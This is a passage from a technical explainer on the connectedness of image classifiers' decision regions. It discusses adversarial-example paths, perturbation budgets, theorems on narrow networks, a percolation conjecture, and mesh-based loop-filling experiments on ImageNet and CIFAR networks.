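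An output at an RMS distance of 0.008 from the dog photograph nearly fits in the usual 8/255 ball, since at most about 7 percent of its values can differ from the photograph's by more than 8/255. A researcher could reduce those differences to 8/255, leave the other values unchanged, and measure confidence along the line again. If confidence stayed high, the usual ball would also contain a suitable point, and the budget would no longer plausibly explain the drop in confidence.

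The GoogLeNet study is also evidence against the budget being the main cause. Its lightly penalised attack runs for 512 steps with a learning rate of 0.005, which is enough to change many values by far more than 8/255, yet confidence still drops along the straight line. Vrabel and colleagues don't report how large the perturbations became, so the optimiser may have stopped close to the source image because the loss was already low there. In that case, the objective kept the change small, and a larger budget would have made no difference.

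For the adversarially trained networks, however, the budget does exclude the examples that LST found. LST's outputs for the robust ResNet-50 are on average 0.746 from their destinations, about 48 times the budget of 4/255 used in training, and at least 97 percent of them must lie outside the ball of radius 4/255. The same holds for the robust DeiT-S, where the average distance is 0.821. An L∞ attack limited to 4/255 could not return points outside that ball, whatever its objective.

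This exclusion depends strongly on the norm. The robust ResNet-50's outputs have an average L2 distance of 11, which is less than the distance of 12.2 from the center of an L∞ ball of radius 8/255 to its corners. The large L∞ distance comes from a small number of values. In an output at that average L2 distance, at most about 500 of the 150,528 values can differ by half the brightness range or more. An L2 budget of 12.2 would include this network's average output but not the robust DeiT-S's.

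On CIFAR-10, the typical output for a robust network lies outside the training ball in both norms. Balasubramanian and colleagues report mean L∞ distances of 0.60 to 0.65 for three robust networks trained with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. Their RMS figures convert to L2 distances of 6 to 7, while the corners of the training ball are at 1.74. The normal network's outputs were much closer, at 0.071 in L∞ and 1.1 in L2.

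These distances don't prove that the balls around photographs contain no well-connected point in a robust network. As LST moves toward the destination, it reduces the overall difference, but not specifically the largest change to a single value. Balasubramanian and colleagues also note that robust networks need more iterations, but they stopped at 400 for all four ImageNet networks. A search designed for the L∞ norm might find closer examples. It might also find none, since many attacks fail against an adversarially trained network at its training budget, and then there would be no adversarial example to connect.

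The search objective is therefore the more likely cause of the drop in confidence for the normal ResNet-50, but an L∞ budget of the usual size is an obstacle for the robust networks.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

A direct test would change one factor at a time while keeping the same networks and pairs of photographs. It could use a normally trained ResNet-50, an adversarially trained one, and about 1,000 pairs. The networks should classify both photographs in each pair correctly with high confidence, so that poorly classified endpoints don't add to the measured barriers. For every pair, the test would also include a line from the goose to a second real goose, which would provide the baseline missing from the 2023 plot.

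The experiment would vary four things:

- The budget could run from 2/255 to 32/255 in L∞, with a separate series in L2.
- The attack could minimise the target loss at the end of the line, match the features of the real goose, or minimise the worst loss anywhere on the line.
- The path could be the straight line or a path with repaired midpoints.
- The criterion could be the lowest confidence on the path or the label alone, with both recorded for every pair.

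The attack that minimises the worst loss on the line is the main addition. It solves

minimise max_λ CE(f(λg + (1 − λ)(x + δ)), t) over δ,

subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d,

where t is "goose" and λ runs from 0 to 1. Projected gradient descent needs only a small change to handle this. At each step, it computes the loss at, say, ten positions on the line and picks the position with the highest loss. The gradient with respect to δ is 1 − λ times the gradient with respect to the image at that position. The rest of the loop stays the same.

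Kim and colleagues have already optimized curves between perturbations. Their evolutionary attack bends each curve to raise the loss a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along. They argue that an attack on one image tends to end at a sharp maximum of the loss, and that requiring success at several points steers the search toward flatter areas. Their objective is untargeted and adds up the losses, whereas a test of connectedness needs a fixed target and the worst loss on the path. A low average doesn't rule out a break in the path. If 49 points have a loss of 0.01 and one has a loss of 6, the average is only 0.13, but confidence at the bad point is 0.0025.

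The possible results would point to different causes:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| At the same budget, the ordinary attack produces a valley and the line-based attack does not | The objective |
| The line-based attack produces a valley at small budgets but not at larger ones | The budget |
| Both attacks produce a valley at every budget, and a bent path avoids it | The straight path |
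| Lines between two real geese have equally deep valleys | The general shape of the class region |
| Bent paths fail as well | A separate piece of the region, or a failed search |

More than one row may apply, for instance if the objective matters in the normal network and the budget in the robust one. The second row needs care, because a line-based attack can miss a suitable perturbation. To make that less likely, the researchers could start some runs from LST outputs cut back to fit the ball, and others from random points. A success at a small budget also counts at every larger one, since the larger ball contains the same perturbation.

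The path search needs a test with a known answer, to check that it can fail. Swaminathan and Akgün did this for their loops by building an artificial class region with a hole of known size and running their surface-filling method on a loop around it. With a resolution of half a brightness step, the method correctly failed for holes with radii from 0.5 to 12 steps, but it missed holes with radii of 0.25 or less. For the hole of radius 12, the program's success flag was still "true" because the program returned a surface, even though 14,732 of the patches had only reached the limit on subdivision.

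For paths, the equivalent would be a region in two pieces separated by a gap of known width, such as all images in which one chosen value is below 0.4 or above 0.6. No continuous path connects the two pieces, so any path the method returns between them is an error. Narrowing the gap would show how small a gap the sampling can detect.

These attacks need only modest computing time. On one graphics card, Balasubramanian and colleagues needed about 25 seconds for 100 steps of projected gradient descent on a batch of 100 images, and about 102 seconds for 400 iterations of LST. At the gradient descent speed, a line-based attack that evaluates ten positions per step would take about 42 minutes for 1,000 pairs, or three and a half hours for five budgets. Bent paths would take longer, since each one may need thousands of label checks.

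## What theory and sampling can establish about connectivity

Connectedness is a property of a whole class region, but a path search checks only a finite number of points. Even a thousand successful paths with ten thousand label checks each leave nearly all of the region unchecked. A theorem about the network could cover every pair of inputs, but such theorems exist only for networks with narrow layers.

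### Narrow networks

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and passes each number through an *activation function*. The number of values it outputs is its *width*. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved that every class region is connected if a network meets three conditions:

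- No hidden layer is wider than the layer before it, and the first is no wider than the input.
- Every hidden layer's weight matrix has full rank, so the layer can produce any combination of values before the activation function.
- The activation function is continuous, always increasing and takes every real value. Leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by a small constant such as 0.1, qualifies.

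The proof works backwards from the label "goose" to the images:

1. In the space of the last hidden layer's outputs, "goose" outscores each rival class on one side of a flat boundary. The points on the correct side of all these boundaries form a convex set, which is connected.
2. Undo the activation function. Its inverse is continuous, so the set stays in one piece.
3. Undo the matrix. Each point in the set comes from one point in the previous layer's space, plus any movement in the directions that the matrix ignores. Adding those directions doesn't split the set.
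4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each earlier layer.

If a layer is wider than its input, step 3 can fail. The layer's outputs then fill only a thin slice of the wider space, and a slice through a connected set can be in two pieces, as when a straight line cuts both arms of a horseshoe. An example adapted from Nguyen and colleagues has one input value x and two hidden units. The network assigns the class when

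leaky(x − 1) + leaky(−x − 1) > −0.2,

where "leaky" is leaky ReLU with the constant 0.1. The left side is exactly −0.2 for every x from −1 to 1, and it is 0.7 at both −2 and 2. The class region therefore consists of all x below −1 and all x above 1, which are separate pieces. One more hidden unit than there are inputs is enough to break the guarantee.

The theorem applies to both trained and untrained weights. Full rank is a mild condition, because the randomness of training makes an exact loss of rank very unlikely.

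Nguyen and colleagues also used a targeted adversarial example to illustrate the theorem. They rotated an image of the digit 1. Rotations between −5 and 5 degrees formed the "red" class, and rotations of 15 to 20 degrees in either direction formed the "blue" class. They trained a network with 784 hidden units, as many as there are pixels, so the theorem guaranteed a connected blue region. They then altered a red image until the network classified it as blue, and drew straight lines from it to two blue images, one from each direction of rotation. The network classified about 10,000 points on each line as blue with high confidence. The two lines linked the two groups of blue images through the altered red image.

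ReLU, the activation function in ResNet-50, turns every negative number into zero, so it doesn't meet the third condition. Nguyen and colleagues give an example of a disconnected class region in a ReLU network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each. *When Can Neural Networks Learn Connected Decision Regions?* (Le and Phung, 2019) proves the same guarantee for ReLU networks with a single full-rank hidden layer no wider than the input. For deeper ReLU networks, the proof requires further conditions on the signs of the weights and biases, and ordinary training doesn't enforce these conditions.

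A weaker result covers ReLU networks of any depth. In *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder prove that if no layer is wider than the input, every connected piece of a class region extends to infinity. Any piece that contains a valid image must therefore reach the surface of the cube of valid images, but a region may still have several such pieces.

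Their work also shows why it matters where a path may go. One of their examples takes two inputs between −1 and 1, and assigns the class when

max((x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, 0) − 2 max(x₂ − x₁ − 1, 0) − ¼ < 0.

The region has two separate parts inside the square of allowed inputs, in the corners around (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). These parts join outside the square, for instance along a path that bends at (−1.5, 0). Swaminathan and Akgün's path search lets pixel values leave the valid range, so it could follow such a path.

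### Why the theorems do not cover ImageNet networks

The first layer of ResNet-50 applies 64 filters at 112 × 112 positions, producing 802,816 outputs from 150,528 inputs. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* that a convolutional layer is a special case of an ordinary layer, in which each unit takes input from only a few neighbouring values and many units share weights. All 802,816 outputs therefore count toward the width. The small CIFAR-100 network that Swaminathan and Akgün trained is also too wide, since its first layer has 65,536 outputs for 3,072 inputs.

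A network that is too wide for the theorems may still have connected class regions, but in general, width and depth permit extreme fragmentation. Ergen and Grillo (2023) prove this in *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks* with a construction that folds the input space like paper. In two dimensions, a layer of eight units can fold a square so that each of 16 smaller squares maps onto the whole square. Three such layers divide the square into 16³, or 4,096, small squares, and any pattern the remaining layers produce appears in each of them, sometimes mirrored. The number of separate pieces can therefore grow exponentially with depth.

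Ergen and Grillo chose these weights by hand, and there is no evidence that training on photographs leads to them. But the construction does not depend on exact weights, because small changes to them preserve the number of pieces. A proof that a wide network has connected class regions would therefore have to use some property of its weights, not only its size and activation function.

Experiments by Beise and colleagues suggest that a network doesn't need bounded regions to separate real image classes. They trained ReLU networks to separate a sphere from a larger sphere around it, which requires a bounded region, and only networks wider than the input reached 100 percent accuracy. But on MNIST and two similar collections, networks much narrower than the input classified every training image correctly, even though every piece of their class regions extends to infinity.

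### The percolation conjecture

Vrabel and colleagues propose that connectedness instead comes from the large number of dimensions. *Percolation theory* is the study of when randomly filled cells in a grid form a cluster that spans it. In a flat grid of squares, this happens once about 59 percent of the cells are filled. With more dimensions, each cell has more neighbours, and a much smaller share is enough.

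Their conjecture is about untrained networks with random weights. It states that two random inputs with similar outputs are almost always connected by a path along which the output barely changes, and that the chance of an exception shrinks exponentially as the number of input values grows. The argument for it has three steps:

1. Divide the input space into cubes so small that the network's output is nearly constant within each one.
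2. Label each cube with the narrow range that contains its outputs.
3. Treat the labels as independent random draws, and apply percolation theory to the cubes with the same label.

A rough calculation shows how strong the third step is. A cube in 150,528 dimensions has 301,056 neighbours that share a face with it. If each cube had one of 1,000 labels at random, about 301 of a given cube's neighbours would share its label, and the probability that none did would be 0.999^301,056, or about 10⁻¹³¹.

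Vrabel and colleagues call the independence assumption "not realistic", since nearby inputs produce strongly correlated outputs even in an untrained network. They therefore present the statement as a conjecture. They expect the correlations to help, because neighbouring cubes then match more often than by chance.

That expectation needs its own proof. Correlation gathers matching cubes into large patches, but those patches may not meet. In the earlier two-piece test region, where one chosen value is below 0.4 or above 0.6, nearly every small cube is surrounded by matching cubes, yet the wall between 0.4 and 0.6 separates the pieces in any number of dimensions. A random network may be very unlikely to produce such a wall, but the cube-counting argument doesn't show this.

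The direct evidence for untrained networks is one illustrated pair of synthetic inputs to a ResNet18 that takes CIFAR-sized images. Two rounds of repair gave a four-segment path between them, with loss below 0.001 throughout. On an untrained GoogLeNet, which takes much larger inputs, the optimiser found no suitable inputs. Vrabel and colleagues followed a ResNet18 through training, a case the conjecture doesn't cover. The barriers on straight lines fell at first and then levelled off, while the variation between pairs grew.

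### What a sample of paths supports

There is no theorem for trained ImageNet networks, so the evidence for connectedness comes from samples. Fawzi and colleagues found a path for each of 1,000 pairs of a photograph and a targeted adversarial example. If the pairs were a random sample and every path was genuine, the true failure rate for such pairs is below about 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This is good evidence that separate pieces are rare among adversarial examples made by the same method on the same network, but weak evidence about examples made with another objective or a larger budget.

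Pairs of photographs are less likely to reveal small pieces. Suppose every class region had a second piece that contained 5 percent of the photographs with that label. About 9.5 percent of random pairs would then have one photograph in each piece, and a sample of 1,000 pairs would almost certainly include some of them. If the second piece contained only 0.1 percent of the photographs, the sample would have a 14 percent chance of including no such pair. It would never reveal a piece made up entirely of images that look like static.

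*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) took all the test images of ships that a network classified correctly and tested the straight line between every pair. Of these lines, 89 percent stayed in the "ship" region. The least connected image had such lines to 220 others, and chains of them linked every pair. These results support the conclusion that all these ships lie in one connected piece of the region. The paper goes further and concludes that the region is star-shaped, but the results don't establish that it has the required centre, a single point whose straight lines to all other points in the region stay inside it.

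Each of these results also depends on the label staying the same between the points checked. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes an algorithm that can check this along a straight line in the input space of a ReLU network. It follows the line through the network layer by layer and finds every point where a unit switches between zero and a positive value. All the logits are linear between neighbouring switches, so if "goose" has the highest logit at both ends of such a stretch, it has the highest logit throughout. A finite number of checks therefore covers the whole line, apart from rounding errors.

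*SyReNN* (2021), a software tool, extends this to flat two-dimensional pieces of the input space. But according to the survey *When to Trust AI* (2023), exact methods for finding all the inputs that produce a given output take exponential time in the worst case, so researchers use approximations. So for a network such as ResNet-50, it may be possible to prove that a particular bent path stays in a class region, but not to map the whole region. Transformers such as ViT-B/16 would need another method because they are not piecewise linear.

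### Filling a loop with a surface

Swaminathan and Akgün test a class region for holes using loops that each join four images with the same label. If a surface spans a loop without leaving the region, the two routes along the loop between opposite images can be deformed into each other within the region.

A region in a high-dimensional space can still have holes, but an obstacle must extend in almost all of the dimensions to trap a loop or split the region in two. In a room, a pole from floor to ceiling can trap a loop of string around it, but a ball hanging in the air can't, because the string can slip over it. In 150,528 dimensions, the equivalent of the pole extends in 150,526 dimensions, and a wall that separates a region into two pieces must extend in 150,527.

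The method covers the loop with a mesh of four-cornered patches:

1. Start with one patch that has the four images as its corners and blends them in between.
2. Check the label on a grid of points across the patch. If every point has the right label, accept the patch.
3. Otherwise, split the patch into four by adding a point in the middle of each edge and one in the centre. Points on the loop itself stay on its fixed paths.
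4. If a new interior point has the wrong label, move it into the class region with a small targeted attack of up to 50 gradient steps. Then use repeated halving to bring it back close to the boundary.
5. Accept a patch without checking its interior once its corners have the right label and are all within a threshold τ of each other. By default, τ is half a brightness step out of 255, as a root-mean-square difference over all the values.
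6. Stop after 14 levels of splitting. If any patch has passed neither test by then, count the loop as unresolved.

On ImageNet, Swaminathan and Akgün tested 1,000 loops on each of six trained networks: two transformers (Swin-T and ViT-B/16) and four convolutional networks (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0, ConvNeXt-Tiny and DenseNet-121). All 6,000 loops met the acceptance rule, and none needed more than 10 levels. The average number of patches ranged from 4,462 for Swin-T to 24,248 for DenseNet-121.

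They also compared trained and random versions of a network for CIFAR-100. The random network gave all 10,000 test images the same label, so they subtracted each class's average logit to get a variety of labels.

| Network | Loops | Accepted | Median patches | Median repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, first run | 1,000 | 1,000 | 7,960 | 5,239 |
| Trained, second run | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8,482 | 5,535 |
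| Adjusted random, first | 770 | 394 | 64,564 | 54,820 |
| Adjusted random, second | 750 | 483 | 60,690 | 50,218 |

The method filled all 2,000 loops in the trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in the random ones. The other 643 reached the limit of 14 levels of splitting. They may surround real holes, or filling them may take more than 14 levels. The adjustment also changed the random networks' class regions, so training may not account for the whole difference.

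The results on random networks also fit the percolation conjecture's claim that untrained networks have connected regions. The method can try to fill a loop only after finding its four paths, so the path search evidently succeeded on all 1,520. However, the conjecture requires a nearly constant output, and these paths only preserve the label.

### Resolution as the limit

In a test with an artificial hole, the method detected the hole at radii of τ or more and missed it at radii of τ/2 or less, so a loop that the method accepts can still surround a hole. The test region was a ring in two coordinates and unrestricted in the other 3,070.

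The outcomes differ because of the hole's size. However finely the method splits the surface, at least one patch must have corners that surround the hole. If the hole has a radius of 0.5 brightness steps, two of those corners are at least 0.87 apart, which is more than τ, so the patch can never pass by size. If the radius is 0.25, four corners around the edge can all be within 0.5 of each other. The patch then passes by size, and the method never checks its interior.

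A threshold of half a brightness step amounts to an L2 distance of about 0.76 over 150,528 values. Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack moves an ImageNet photograph by 0.96 on average to reach a chosen class. A patch can therefore meet the size threshold even though it is almost as wide as the distance from a photograph to another class region. This comparison overstates the danger, because attacks search for the most sensitive direction and a patch usually doesn't lie along it. Still, the threshold isn't negligible by the standards of adversarial examples.

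Swaminathan and Akgün checked two Swin-T surfaces more closely, at 4,225 points each. One had no errors. The other had six points with the wrong label, all inside patches accepted because of their size, so it leaves the class region even though its loop counts among the 6,000 successes. A finer mesh might repair it.

Finer meshes need many more patches. For 112 loops that the method filled at four different thresholds, the average number of patches more than tripled with each halving of τ, rising from 820 at τ = 1 to 29,514 at τ = 0.125. Some attempts at other thresholds also failed because the program could not repair a point: 6 of 249 at τ = 1, 4 of 218 at 0.25 and 3 of 121 at 0.125. These were different sets of loops, so the figures don't show whether failure becomes more likely as the mesh gets finer.

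### Many small corrections instead of one ball

The repairs in the mesh are targeted attacks, and they are very small. On one DenseNet-121 surface, the method made 11,292 repairs, and the largest moved a point by less than a tenth of τ, or about 0.07 in L2 distance. The corners of an L∞ ball of radius 8/255 are more than 160 times that distance from its centre. The largest repairs on the two Swin-T surfaces were even smaller.

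An attack with a budget of 0.07 would almost never turn a photograph of a dog into a "goose". Along a route between two photographs of geese, corrections of that size can be enough to keep the route in the "goose" region, because each one starts from a new point already in or very near it. Together, these corrections can guide a surface between images that may be a distance of more than 100 apart. The budget therefore limits each search but not the total distance that a chain of searches can cover.

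The chain is also limited by the spacing of its checks. A successful mesh doesn't show what lies between its points, just as a failed attack in a small ball doesn't show what lies outside the ball. In ReLU networks, exact methods for lines and flat patches could close those gaps along particular routes, but a larger perturbation budget would not close them.

### Pixel space and natural images

One can object that these experiments all test connectivity in the wrong space, since most points on the paths are blends that no camera would record. Researchers commonly assume that natural images lie on or near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. If a path had to stay on that surface, a class region that is connected in pixel space might split into several pieces.

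The connectivity is known for the rotated digits. Among rotations of the digit, the blue class is in two pieces, because turning the image from −15 to 15 degrees passes through the red class. In pixel space, however, the network's blue region is connected by a path through images that look red. Nguyen and colleagues consider this kind of connection a defect. They think the ideal class regions are probably disconnected, and that a network too narrow to separate them has to create routes that an attacker can use. They recommend at least one layer wider than the input.

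Connectedness in pixel space is the relevant kind for questions about the classifier as a function, because the classifier labels every array of numbers it receives and an attacker can submit any of them. It is also the relevant kind for the altered photograph of a dog, whose label "goose" has little to do with what natural geese look like.

Connectedness among natural images is more relevant to what the network has learned about geese. One test is whether the network keeps the label "goose" while a picture of a goose in the water changes gradually, through realistic pictures, into one of a goose in flight. This test requires a definition of a natural image. An image generator could supply the intermediate pictures, but a failure might then be due to the generator rather than the network.

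A compromise would be to allow any path that stays within a distance ε of natural images. If ε = 0, the altered dog is probably excluded from the start. If ε is very large, every blend is allowed, and the question is again about pixel space. An intermediate ε would act as a perturbation budget for each point on the path. It would allow slightly altered photographs but usually exclude a double exposure of a dog and a goose, which would be too far from any natural image.
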